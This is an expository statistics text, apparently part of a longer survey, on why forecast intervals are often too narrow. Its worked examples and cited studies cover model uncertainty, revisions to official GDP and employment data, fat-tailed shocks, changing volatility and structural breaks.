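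The network that uses the last four months as inputs leaves out the yearly cycle, and the one with 61 coefficients has far too many. They forecast about equally badly, but an interval from the second would be less than a third as wide. This happens even though the residual standard deviations are calculated with the usual divisor, which allows for the number of coefficients. The 61-coefficient network also had the best Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes each coefficient, of all the networks. The network with six coefficients had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which has a larger penalty.

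The simple network's large residuals widened its forecast intervals, but not enough for longer forecasts. When it forecast all of 1960 from the end of 1959, its typical error was 221,000 passengers a month, in a series that peaked at 622,000.

Faraway and Chatfield conclude that the out-of-sample standard deviation was typically about twice the in-sample one. Overfitting cannot explain all of that gap, because the error also doubled for the Box-Jenkins model, which has only two coefficients. The air travel market may have changed, and twelve errors are a small sample. But such gaps are common. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined 1,001 series and found that the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal rate in the fitting period and much higher in the forecast period.

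### The chance that another model was right

Model selection methods often choose the wrong model when the sample is short. An ARMA($p,q$) model predicts a series from its last $p$ values and its last $q$ shocks. *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model*, by González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues, cites a test on samples of 50 observations from an ARMA(1,2). The selection method found the right $p$ and $q$ only 34% of the time, and otherwise chose models such as an ARMA(2,0) or an ARMA(3,0).

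A wrong model does the most damage at long horizons. One step ahead, the residuals already reflect much of the misfit, but further ahead the interval's width depends on how long the model implies shocks last. The simulation on freerangestats.info used 10,000 series whose period-to-period changes followed an ARMA(1,1), and the intervals did well when the software was given the form of the model. When the software had to choose the orders and the amount of differencing itself for the same series, coverage of the 80% and 95% intervals was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew over the ten periods forecast. The post tentatively attributes most of the shortfall to the choice of differencing.

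The running example suggests why. Suppose the forecaster thinks growth might be a random walk instead of an AR(1). Weights based on the BIC would give the random walk about an 11% chance. If model $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, forecast $\mu_i$ and forecast variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average forecast, the total variance is

$$\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

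The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second measures how far apart their forecasts are. One quarter ahead, the AR(1) forecasts 0.9 and the random walk 1.3, with variances of 0.64 and 0.85, and the total standard deviation is 3% above the AR(1)'s. Four quarters ahead, the forecasts are 0.55 and 1.3, with variances of 0.85 and 3.41, and the total standard deviation is 19% above the AR(1)'s. Including the random walk, which has a one in nine chance of being right, therefore widens the year-ahead forecast about as much as all the corrections for estimation error together, including the one for bias.

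Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, tried to measure the same effect directly. They simulated series of 25 to 400 observations from eight ARMA models and built bootstrap intervals in two ways. One method treated the orders with the best AIC as the true ones, and the other chose the orders again for each artificial series. These are the results for 95% intervals when the true model was an ARMA(1,1) with normal shocks.

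| Observations | Coverage, orders chosen once | Coverage, choice repeated | Extra length from repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.9% | 98.7% | 43% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 96.6% | 13% |
| 100 | 93.0% | 97.4% | 22% |
| 400 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 6% |

The figures are rough because, by the formulas in the paper, each comes from a single interval, which Lu and Wang checked against 1,000 future values drawn from the fitted coefficients instead of the true ones. The figures therefore leave out coefficient error and depend heavily on one simulated series. As in the larger simulation, though, fixing the orders after a search lowers coverage in short samples.

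### Ten models of the oil price

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil. They ran ten leading econometric models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth, but their report concentrated on a single "reference" scenario. Draper averaged the ten reference forecasts for 1986 and got about $39 a barrel. The spread between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper, citing RAND's *Forecast Models and Policy Analysis*, reports that governments and companies had by then invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

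Draper then calculated the range the group could have given in 1980 with the same material. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08, weighted the ten models equally, and assumed that any single forecast had a standard deviation of 25% of its value. The new 90% range, $20 to $92, was three times as wide but still missed the actual price of $13, partly because most of the widening was upwards. That price was just below the distribution's 1% point of $14.

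The variance of that distribution was 895. Differences between scenarios contributed 354 and differences between models 363, or about 40% each. Uncertainty within a given model and scenario contributed the other 178, or 20%, and a plug-in interval includes only this part. That share depends on the assumed 25%, because the forum made no estimate of its own. Draper considered values from 5% to 30%, which would give shares from about 1% to 26%. Even at 30%, differences between models and scenarios would account for nearly three quarters of the variance.

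Chatfield, summarizing the case, writes that the models' intervals for 1990 all missed the outcome. According to Draper's own account, the forum gave no intervals, and the year was 1986.

Several statisticians who discussed Draper's paper accepted his diagnosis but not his weights. David Cox asked where the prior probabilities would come from, and pointed to a 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales that showed the results of 11 models and discussed their merits in words. John Tukey objected to averaging at all. If a forecaster starts with one reasonable model that gives wide limits and adds nine that give narrow ones, the average gets narrower, but the wide model is no less likely to be the closest to reality. Tukey would have quoted the widest limits among the reasonable models. Draper found that other scenario weights led to similar conclusions, but that doesn't answer Tukey's objection.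 Bayesian model averaging, the formal version of Draper's weighting, is open to the same objections.

### Predictors that also need forecasts

The scenarios matter because the models used inputs, such as economic growth, whose future values nobody knew. The same problem affects any regression on another variable. If growth depends on a predictor with coefficient $b$, and the predictor's forecast has error variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the growth forecast rises by $b^2\tau^2$.

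Suppose that a 1% rise in the oil price lowers the industry's growth by 0.04 points in the same quarter, and that quarterly changes in the oil price are unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 12%. Adding oil to the AR(1) reduces the residual standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.64, and a plug-in interval shrinks from ±1.57 to ±1.25. But the forecaster doesn't know next quarter's oil price. This adds a variance of (0.04 × 12)² = 0.23, which brings the true forecast standard deviation back to 0.80. The narrower interval covers about 88% of outcomes, and oil has not improved the forecast. Chatfield gives this as one reason models with several variables often forecast no better than models with one.

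### When a well-checked model is enough

Chatfield replies that careful checks, such as testing whether the residuals are uncorrelated, will probably lead to a model that is at least a good approximation. This is fair when the series is long and the candidates are few. With 40 quarters, though, a residual autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.16, so a test at the 5% level rejects a model only if the autocorrelation is larger than about 0.31 in size. If the AR(1) in the running example is right, the residuals from a random walk, which are the changes in growth, have an autocorrelation of −0.25 from one quarter to the next. The random walk would therefore usually pass as well.

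Checking a model is also part of the search for one. Spanos (2000) lists diagnostic testing among the activities people call data mining, along with choosing predictors and changing a model's assumptions, because they all use the same data twice. Copas and Eguchi call it a tacit assumption that an acceptable fit makes a model's inferences valid.

That assumption fails in Draper's other example. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data on damage to its rubber seals from 23 flights, none of them launched below 53°F. The forecast for launch day was 31°F. Five models fitted the 23 flights almost identically, so checking them against those flights could not have settled which was right. Their average estimates of the probability of damage to a seal at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

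David Spiegelhalter, in the discussion of Draper's paper, worked out that a single model is good enough unless some other reasonably probable model has a much larger forecast variance or a very different forecast. By that standard, the AR(1) in the running example is adequate for next quarter, where allowing for the random walk adds 3% to the standard deviation, but not for next year, where the 95% half-width is 3.62 for the random walk and 1.81 for the AR(1).

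## Data that are revised after publication

The forecast in the running example starts from the latest quarter's growth, 1.3%, and treats that figure as final. It is a first estimate, which the statistical office will revise as better information arrives. Most of the other 39 figures in the sample have already been revised several times. The forecaster therefore measures the model's typical error on revised data, but makes the forecast from a first estimate and often checks it against another first estimate. Depending on the kind of revision, the plug-in interval is too narrow or too wide as a result. Unlike error in the coefficients, this mismatch does not shrink as the series gets longer.

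### Why statistical offices revise

Governments and firms want figures before the best data are available. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an "advance" estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about 30 days after a quarter ends, and second and third estimates after about 60 and 90 days. It updates the figures again every autumn and overhauls them about every five years. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) explains that the early estimates rest on partial data, with trend projections filling the gaps. Tax records and economic censuses come later. The five-yearly overhauls also change definitions, so part of a revision can reflect a change in what the BEA counts.

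BEA quotes growth at annual rates, roughly four times the quarterly ones. BEA (2025) estimated growth in the second quarter of 2025 at 3.0%, then revised it to 3.3% and later to 3.8%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November, revised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

BEA (2026), in *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*, calculates that from 2000 to 2024 estimated GDP growth moved by an average of 0.52 points, in either direction, between the advance and third estimates, and that this average has more than halved since 2010–2014. But much of the revision comes later. Fixler and colleagues compared the early estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest figures and found an average gap of 1.21 points for the advance estimate, with a standard deviation of 1.56. The average gap for the third estimate was 1.19 points, so a forecaster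 who waits two months for it gains almost no accuracy.

Estimates for smaller parts of the economy are revised more. Fixler and colleagues report an average gap of 8.31 points for business investment in structures, and BEA reports an average change of 1.92 points between the initial and annual estimates of growth in individual states.

Employment figures follow a similar cycle. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, has between 10 and 16 days to collect employers' reports for its first monthly estimate of payroll jobs, and many employers miss the deadline. It adds their reports in the next two monthly releases. Since 2003 the monthly change in jobs has moved by an average of 51,000 between the first and third estimates, according to BLS. In 2025, ten months had both a first and a third estimate, and BLS lowered all ten, by an average of 57,000.

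Once a year BLS also replaces its survey-based level of employment with a count drawn mainly from unemployment insurance records. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the March 2025 level by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, compared with an average change of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is a reduction of only 79,000, or 0.1%. The changes by sector in BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) are larger, ranging from a 3% rise in information to a 1.4% fall in wholesale trade. BLS attributes the difference mainly to sampling error, which is greater in more detailed series.

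### Vintages

A vintage is the version of a data series available on a given date. The table shows four vintages of monthly US job growth in 2025, in thousands, from the BLS record of revisions.

| Month | June vintage | July vintage | August vintage | September vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 147 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| May | 139 | 144 | 19 | 19 |
| June | | 147 | 14 | −13 |
| July | | | 73 | 79 |
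| August | | | | 22 |

Each column shows the figures available to forecasters at the time. In July the last three months looked steady, at around 150,000 jobs each. The August release cut the May figure to 19,000 and the June figure to 14,000. A forecaster using an autoregression in July would have started from a June figure 133,000 higher than the one published in August.

Forecasters usually fit the model to the whole of the latest vintage, a practice that Koenig, Dolmas and Piger named end-of-sample estimation in 2003. The vintage mixes old figures, which the statistical office has revised many times, with new ones that it has barely revised. It contains the best available estimate for every period, which is why forecasters defend the practice. But the model's residuals then measure how well mature figures predict other mature figures, while the forecaster has to predict from new ones.

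The recent part of a data series that is still subject to revision can be long. In its annual update of September 2026, BEA (2026) reopened to revision every quarter from the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026, which is 21 quarters, or more than half of a 40-quarter sample.

### News and noise

Whether an interval is too wide or too narrow depends on why the statistical office revised the data. In 1986, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished between revisions that add new information, which they called news, and revisions that correct measurement error in the first estimate, which they called noise.

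News revisions add information that the first estimate lacked. For example, an office with no data yet on an industry's exports may fill the gap with the best available guess. When the real figure arrives, the office revises its estimate by an amount that nobody could have predicted from the first one. Noise revisions remove measurement error. For example, an office may publish the average from a small survey and later replace it with the average from a full count. An unusually high first figure is probably high partly because of sampling error, so a downward revision is predictable.

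This gives a test for each. Let $f_t$ be the first estimate for quarter $t$ and $y_t$ the revised figure. The analyst runs two regressions on past data:

$$f_t-y_t = a+b\,f_t+\text{error},\qquad f_t-y_t = a'+c\,y_t+\text{error}.$$

If revisions are pure news, the first estimate cannot predict them, so $b$ is zero and $c$ is not. If they are pure noise, the measurement error is unrelated to the true figure, so $c$ is zero and $b$ is not. An analyst who rejects only $b=0$ therefore classifies the revisions as noise, and one who rejects only $c=0$ classifies them as news. Rejecting both hypotheses suggests that the revisions are a mixture of news and noise.

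Suppose that in the running example the revisions have a variance of 0.16, and growth in the revised figures has a variance of 0.85. Then $b$ is 0.16 and $c$ is zero if the revisions are pure noise, while $b$ is zero and $c$ is −0.19 if they are pure news. In a sample of 40 quarters, the nonzero coefficient would typically have a t-statistic of around 3 in absolute value, so the tests will usually detect a pure case.

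When revisions are news, first estimates vary less than revised figures because they leave out part of each quarter's shock, and their variance in the example would be 0.69. When revisions are noise, measurement error makes first estimates vary more than revised figures, and their variance would be 1.01.

### What revisions do to coverage

Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, works out the effect on a plug-in interval for an AR(1). Measure growth from its long-run mean, and suppose the office revises each first estimate once, a quarter later, to the true value. Then

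$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\eta_t+v_t,\qquad f_t=y_t-v_t+w_t .$$

The true figure $y_t$ contains two shocks, $\eta_t$ and $v_t$. The office includes $\eta_t$ in its first estimate but learns of $v_t$, the news, only later. The first estimate also contains a measurement error $w_t$, the noise. All three terms are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_\eta^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$.

Clements assumes a sample long enough that error in the coefficients is negligible and almost every figure is final. The fitted coefficient is then $\phi$, and the residual variance is the variance of $\eta_t+v_t$, or $\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma_v^2$. The plug-in interval for next quarter uses this variance.

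The forecast, however, has to start from the first estimate, so it is $\phi f_n$. If the outcome is next quarter's first estimate, the error is

$$f_{n+1}-\phi f_n=\eta_{n+1}+w_{n+1}+\phi\,(v_n-w_n).$$

If the outcome is the revised figure, the error is

$$y_{n+1}-\phi f_n=\eta_{n+1}+v_{n+1}+\phi\,(v_n-w_n).$$

The last term is the same in both cases. It comes from the faulty starting point and always adds to the error. The other terms differ because next quarter's first estimate will include any measurement error but omit any news.

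In the running example $\phi$ is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0.64, which gives a 95% half-width of 1.57. The revision variance is 0.16. If the revisions are news, $\eta_t$ contributes 0.48 of the residual variance and $v_t$ contributes 0.16, but if they are noise, all 0.64 comes from $\eta_t$.

| Revisions | Outcome | Variance of the forecast error | Half-width needed | Coverage of ±1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
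| News | First estimate | 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.52 | 1.41 | 97% |
| Noise | First estimate | 0.64 + 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.84 | 1.80 | 91% |
| News | Revised figure | 0.48 + 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.68 | 1.62 | 94% |
| Noise | Revised figure | 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.68 | 1.62 | 94% |

When revisions are news, meaning they add information that arrived after the first estimate, an interval for the first estimate is too wide. The model is fitted to revised growth, which is harder to predict because it includes that later information. When revisions are noise, meaning they remove measurement error, the interval is too narrow, because the model is fitted to figures without that error but has to predict one that contains it. An interval for the revised figure is too narrow in both cases, because the only mismatch left is that the forecast starts from a faulty first estimate.

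A revision variance of 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.4 points a quarter, is realistic for a whole economy. Fixler and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.56 points at an annual rate for revisions to US GDP, which is 0.39 points at a quarterly rate.

These variances do not depend on the number of observations, so a forecaster with 4,000 quarters of mature data would get the same coverage of 91%, 94% or 97%.

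When the target is the revised figure, coverage depends on the persistence of the series, because the starting error carries over in proportion to $\phi$. Coverage would be 94.7% with $\phi$ at 0.3 and 92.6% with $\phi$ at 0.9. When the target is the first estimate, coverage would be about 92% with noise revisions and 98% with news revisions, even if growth had no persistence.

In the running example, the starting error has almost disappeared four quarters ahead, and the plug-in interval has nearly the right width for revised figures. It still covers about 93% of first estimates when revisions are noise and 97% when they are news.

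Clements shows that the results for noise carry over to autoregressions with more lags and several rounds of revision. The result for news and first estimates is less general, because with several large lag coefficients, the errors in the starting figures can outweigh the news that the first estimate leaves out, making the interval too narrow.

Anyone checking coverage also has to decide which figure counts as the outcome. A trader reacting on publication day needs an interval for the first estimate, while a firm planning capacity cares more about what actually happened to its industry. An interval with the correct half-width for revised figures, 1.62, would contain 92% of first estimates if the revisions were noise and 97.5% if they were news. An evaluator who used first estimates would wrongly conclude that the interval was badly calibrated.

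### Fitting the model to early figures

As a remedy, Clements recommends real-time-vintage estimation, which Koenig and colleagues had proposed for point forecasts. The forecaster fits the model only to figures that have been revised as little as those the forecast will start from. For an AR(1), each row of the regression pairs a quarter's first estimate with the first estimate for the quarter before. For an AR(2), the row also includes the figure for two quarters earlier, after one revision. Each row therefore contains the data a forecaster would have had at the time and the figure the statistical office published next.

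The residual variance then matches the forecast error variance, and the forecaster doesn't need to know whether the revisions are news or noise. In the running example, with a long enough record, the regression would give these one-quarter intervals for the first estimate:

- If revisions are news, the coefficient stays at 0.50 and the residual variance falls to 0.52, so the interval is 0.90 ± 1.41.
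- If revisions are noise, the coefficient falls to 0.42 and the residual variance rises to 0.83, so the interval is 0.84 ± 1.79.

The coefficient falls in the noise case because part of a high first estimate is measurement error, which has no effect on next quarter's growth. The intercept corrects for revisions that consistently go in one direction.

To forecast revised figures, the forecaster regresses them on early figures. This shortens the sample, because the most recent quarters have no revised figure yet. Using the $n$th estimate as the outcome means dropping the last $n-1$ quarters. US national accounts data go through three annual rounds of revision, so $n$ should be about 14, which would shrink a 40-quarter sample to 27. For the four-variable VAR with 17 coefficients per equation, this would lower the one-quarter coverage of a 95% plug-in interval from about 77% to about 63%, according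 to the approximation used earlier for estimation error. Clements compromises by setting $n$ to 3, since third estimates are already based on reasonably complete data.

The method also needs an archive of old vintages. To make a first forecast in 1996 with data from 1984 onwards, Clements needed 12 years of earlier vintages, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has collected for the main US series. Many industry series have no such archive. The method also assumes that revisions follow the same pattern throughout the sample. If early revisions to GDP have halved in size, as BEA reports, past revisions are a poor guide to how much today's first estimates will change.

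Clements simulated these effects with a published model of revisions to US output growth, and chose the number of lags with a standard criterion. The table gives the share of first estimates that fell inside nominal 90% intervals when revisions are large relative to the ordinary shocks.

| Observations | Latest vintage, news | Latest vintage, noise | Real-time vintages, news | Real-time vintages, noise | No revisions |
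|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 84% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| 25 | 90% | 79% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 50 | 92% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| 200 | 94% | 82% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With real-time vintages, coverage is close to what it would be without revisions, and it improves as the sample grows. With the latest vintage, coverage converges to the wrong level as the sample grows. It is 90% at 25 observations only because two errors offset each other. News makes the interval too wide, while ignoring estimation error makes it too narrow. Correcting only the estimation error would therefore leave that interval too wide.

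In the table, Clements kept the revisions the same size as in the original model but cut the standard deviation of the ordinary shocks to a quarter of its estimated size, which made the revisions larger relative to the shocks. With the shocks at their estimated size, coverage from the latest vintage with 200 observations was between 89% and 93%. For US output growth, then, revisions may change the coverage of a 90% interval by only a few percentage points.

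The simulations also show that the lost quarters reduce coverage when the sample is small. In forecasts of revised figures, with news revisions, the same reduced shocks and 15 observations, nominal 90% intervals covered 66% of outcomes with the adapted method and 81% with the latest vintage. With 50 observations, both covered 88%.

### Twenty-five US series

Clements then tested the method on 25 US series, including GDP, its main components, prices, incomes and unemployment. For each quarter from 1996 to early 2011, except two with gaps in the data, Clements fitted an AR(2) once to the latest vintage and once to real-time vintages, and used each fit to forecast the first estimate one quarter ahead. According to the two regression tests, revisions were news in nine series, noise in seven and neither in nine. As the derivation predicts, the residual standard deviation was larger with the latest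 vintage than with real-time vintages for all nine news series, and smaller for all seven noise series.

Coverage was closer to nominal with real-time vintages than with the latest vintage for 20 of the 25 series at the 50% level, 21 at the 75% level and 18 at the 90% level. The table shows three of the series. The ratio compares the residual standard deviation from real-time vintages with that from the latest vintage.

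| Series | Revisions | Ratio | 75% interval, latest vintage | 75%, real-time vintages | 90% interval, latest vintage | 90%, real-time vintages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | News | 0.46 | 91% | 81% | 98% | 90% |
| Spending on nondurable goods | Noise | 1.27 | 60% | 72% | 79% | 86% |
| Real GDP | Mixed | 0.87 | 78% | 72% | 93% | 86% |

For real GDP, the change of method made little difference to accuracy, because the intervals went from slightly too wide to slightly too narrow. With 58 forecasts per series, the standard error of a 90% hit rate is about four points, so small differences for a single series mean little. The pattern across the 25 series is stronger evidence, although many of them overlap, such as consumer spending and its nondurable part. Clements also ran Christoffersen's test of the overall miss rate at the 5% significance level. For the 90% intervals,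 the test rejected correct coverage for nine series with the latest vintage and two with real-time vintages.

Nearly all of the gain came from the width of the intervals. For most series, point forecasts were about as accurate with real-time vintages as without them. The vintages cut the typical error by 5% for real GDP growth but raised it by 32% for dividends.

The benefit was also smaller for later figures. When Clements used the adapted method with $n=3$ to forecast the third estimate, its coverage was closer to nominal for 18, 22 and 16 series at the three levels, though formal tests rejected the two methods about equally often. For fully revised figures, the counts were 14, 12 and 11, no better than chance. One reason, according to the derivation, is that the latest-vintage interval is only slightly too narrow for revised figures. Another is that $n=3$ targets the third estimate, not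 the final one.

### Modelling growth and its revisions together

A more ambitious approach treats the true figures as unknown and estimates them along with the forecast. Clements and Galvão, in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty* (2023), build on a method that Kishor and Koenig published in 2012. Their model has two blocks:

$$\begin{aligned} y_t&=c+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_4y_{t-4}+e_t,\\ r_t&=k+K\,r_{t-1}+u_t .\end{aligned}$$

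The vector $y_t$ holds the true values of output growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. The vector $r_t$ holds the gaps between each early estimate and the true value, for output growth and inflation only, because interest rates are not revised and revisions to unemployment are rare and small. Clements and Galvão take the eighth estimate, published about two years after the first, as the true value. The errors $e_t$ and $u_t$ can be correlated, so the model can represent news as well as noise.

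The first block is a Bayesian VAR (BVAR), whose priors shrink the coefficients. Clements and Galvão also let the size of typical shocks drift over time (stochastic volatility). They estimate the model by simulation, repeatedly drawing plausible coefficients and then plausible true values for the quarters the statistical office has not finished revising. Each draw produces one possible future, so the spread of these futures includes uncertainty about the current state of the economy.

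A simplified version of the running example shows how the model estimates the latest quarter. Suppose revisions are noise with variance 0.16, and the previous quarter's final figure was 0.9%. The AR(1) would have predicted 0.7% for the latest quarter, with an error variance of 0.64, and the first estimate is 1.3%. Weighting each by the inverse of its error variance puts 80% on the first estimate and 20% on the prediction. The combined estimate is 1.18%, with an error variance of 0.128. The forecast for next quarter is then 0.84%, with a half-width of 1.61 for the revised figure and 1.79 for the first estimate. The forecaster gets both intervals from one model without dropping recent quarters.

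The full model is much larger, with 18 equations, seven for the revisions to each of two series and four for the true values. Clements and Galvão had US data back to 1965 but UK data only back to 1990. An industry with 40 quarters of figures would have too little data to estimate a model of this size without very strong priors.

They compared it with the same BVAR fitted to the latest vintage, using 68 forecast origins for the United States from 2000 to early 2017 and 50 for the United Kingdom from late 2004. They used the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome, so lower is better. The table shows the change in the average log score from using the joint model. An asterisk marks an improvement significant at the 10% level in a one-sided test.

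| Series and horizon | First estimate | Eighth estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US output growth, one quarter | −0.096* | −0.030 |
| US inflation, one quarter | −0.112* | −0.123* |
| US output growth, one year | +0.018 | −0.045* |
| US inflation, one year | +0.070 | +0.056 |
| UK output growth, one quarter | −0.080 | −0.143 |
| UK inflation, one quarter | −0.068 | +0.072 |
| UK output growth, one year | −1.568* | −1.944* |
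| UK inflation, one year | −0.004 | −0.024 |

A fall of 0.1 means that the model gave the typical outcome about 10% more density. The US gains are about that size and mostly limited to one quarter ahead, and the inflation forecasts got worse at one year. The UK gains for year-ahead growth are much larger but only just pass the test, which suggests that a few very bad forecasts account for most of them. The benchmark's score for year-ahead growth was 3.55, compared with 0.82 one quarter ahead. The log score rewards better centring as well as better width, so these results do not translate directly into coverage.

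Clements and Galvão also fitted the BVAR to real-time vintages, without the revision equations. The variance of its forecasts for UK inflation in 2009–2011 was almost half that of the latest-vintage model, as news revisions would produce. For US inflation, its variance was mostly larger than the latest-vintage model's, as noise revisions would imply. One passage in the paper prints the two inequalities the wrong way round, but the appendix agrees with Clements's derivation.

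With constant volatility, real-time vintages lowered the log score for one-quarter US growth, measured against first estimates, by 0.098. But they brought no significant improvement once the model allowed for drifting volatility. Clements and Galvão suggest that drifting volatility provides some of the same benefit. The last few figures in the latest vintage differ in volatility from the mature figures before them, and a model with drifting volatility can adapt to the difference.

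They tested this on 288 simulated samples in which the size of the shocks never changed. Adding drifting volatility to a model fitted to the latest vintage made one-quarter forecasts of first estimates worse on average. It improved year-ahead forecasts of growth in about 60% of the samples, but their average score was still worse, so drifting volatility can only partly replace a proper treatment of revisions. Fitting the model to real-time vintages with constant volatility cut the typical one-quarter error for growth by 10% and did better than using the latest vintage in 96% of the samples.

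## Fat tails, changing volatility and structural breaks

The plug-in interval in the running example treats every quarter's shock as a draw from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But in economic data, very large shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies, the typical size of a shock changes over the decades, and the average level of the series sometimes shifts. A longer sample doesn't necessarily help, because the older data may come from an economy that behaved differently.

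### Very large shocks

Student's t with four degrees of freedom is a common example of a fat-tailed distribution. The table shows how often normal intervals would contain the outcome if the shocks followed that distribution and the forecaster knew their standard deviation exactly.

| Nominal coverage | Half-width in standard deviations | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 86% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 95% |
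| 99% | 2.58 | 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 99.0% |

The 95% interval is right, more or less by coincidence. The 80% interval is too wide, because a fat-tailed distribution also has more small shocks, and the 99.9% interval misses ten times as often as stated. A shock of five or more standard deviations in either direction should occur once in 1.7 million quarters under the normal curve, but about once in 470 under this t distribution.

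*Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) describes an unexpected cut in the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate, in the third quarter of 1980, during the Fed's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker. The cut was an extreme outlier for a VAR with normal errors.

Short samples often contain no extreme shocks. If one quarter in 100 brings an extreme shock, about two thirds of 40-quarter samples will have none, and the forecaster will measure only ordinary shocks. Lopsided shocks are a separate problem, which bootstrap intervals can handle by extending further on one side of the forecast than the other.

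### Shocks that change size

If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the half-width of 1.57 falls from 1.96 standard deviations to 0.98, and the nominal 95% interval covers only about 67% of outcomes. A nominal 70% interval would cover only 40%. If the standard deviation had halved instead, the 95% interval would cover almost all outcomes.

Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, used recent American history to argue that assuming constant volatility can make forecast intervals too wide or too narrow. US growth and inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A model with one constant variance, fitted to 1960–2006, would therefore probably have given intervals for 2007 growth that were far too wide. By late 2008 volatility had risen again, and the same kind of model fitted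 to 1985–2008 would probably have given intervals for 2009 that were too narrow.

If shocks were twice as large in the first half of the sample as in the second, the average variance is 2.5 times the current variance, so an interval based on it is 58% too wide. A nominal 70% interval then covers about 90% of outcomes.

Forecasters could drop the old data, but only if they knew when the break came and that it would last. Clark points out that many economists thought the Great Moderation was effectively permanent until the 2007–2009 recession largely reversed it.

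### A mean that shifts

A break in the average level puts the interval in the wrong place, even if its width is right. Suppose the industry's long-run growth rate drops from 0.5% a quarter to −0.5% just after the forecast origin. The AR(1) forecasts still converge to 0.5%. Next quarter's forecast is too high by half a point on average, and the 95% interval covers 90% of outcomes. Four quarters ahead, the forecast is too high by 0.94 points and coverage falls to 83%. Nearly all the outcomes outside the interval fall below it.

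An interval can have the right hit rate and still have this problem. Clark fitted a BVAR with constant variance to rolling 20-year windows of US data and recorded how often its 70% intervals contained the federal funds rate. One quarter ahead they contained 92.6% of outcomes, so they were much too wide. Two years ahead they contained 70.5%, but the model's forecasts reverted to a level that was too high and overshot by 1.25 percentage points on average. At that horizon, 27.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it. The interval was probably still too wide, and reached the right hit rate only because the forecasts were too high.

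### Letting the variance drift

Stochastic volatility replaces the constant variance with one that changes every quarter. For the AR(1), the model is

$$y_t=\mu+\phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\sqrt{\lambda_t}\,u_t,\qquad \log\lambda_t=\log\lambda_{t-1}+\nu_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is a normal shock with variance 1, $\lambda_t$ is the variance of this quarter's shock to growth, and $\nu_t$ is a normal shock to volatility, with variance $\omega^2$. The logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, so the variance stays positive and each volatility shock changes it by a percentage of its current level. In Clark's VAR each equation has its own $\lambda_t$, and a fixed matrix allows the shocks to be correlated across equations.

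Because $\lambda_t$ is unobserved, the variance has to be estimated from the size of recent shocks. A run of large shocks raises the estimate and widens the interval, and a run of small ones does the opposite. If the estimated variance quadruples, the one-quarter interval doubles in width.

Clark forecasts by simulating many possible futures. Each simulation starts from a plausible set of coefficients and current variances, draws the volatility shocks for the next eight quarters, and then draws the economic shocks using the resulting variances. The forecasts therefore include uncertainty about future volatility. With $\omega$ at 0.2, roughly the middle of Clark's prior, the 95% range for the standard deviation eight quarters from now is 0.57 to 1.74 times its present value. Mixing calm and turbulent futures gives the forecast distribution fat tails, even though each shock is drawn from a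 normal distribution.

### Clark's test on US data

Clark forecast US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the funds rate for every quarter from early 1985 to the third quarter of 2008. The growth and inflation forecasts used the data vintage available at the time, and Clark checked them against the second published estimate. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside nominal 70% intervals one quarter ahead. With 95 forecasts, the standard error of that share is nearly five percentage points.

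| Model | Output growth | Unemployment | Inflation | Funds rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressions, constant variance | 95% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Autoregressions, stochastic volatility | 72% | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| BVAR, constant variance | 85% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| BVAR, stochastic volatility | 71% | 73% | 72% | 79% |

Both BVARs use rolling 20-year windows and priors that pull the long-run averages towards plausible values. The rolling window lets the constant-variance BVAR adjust to calmer conditions, but slowly, as the turbulent years drop out. In Clark's charts, the stochastic-volatility model's intervals narrow by the late 1980s, while the constant-variance model's intervals reach a similar width only in roughly the last decade of the test.

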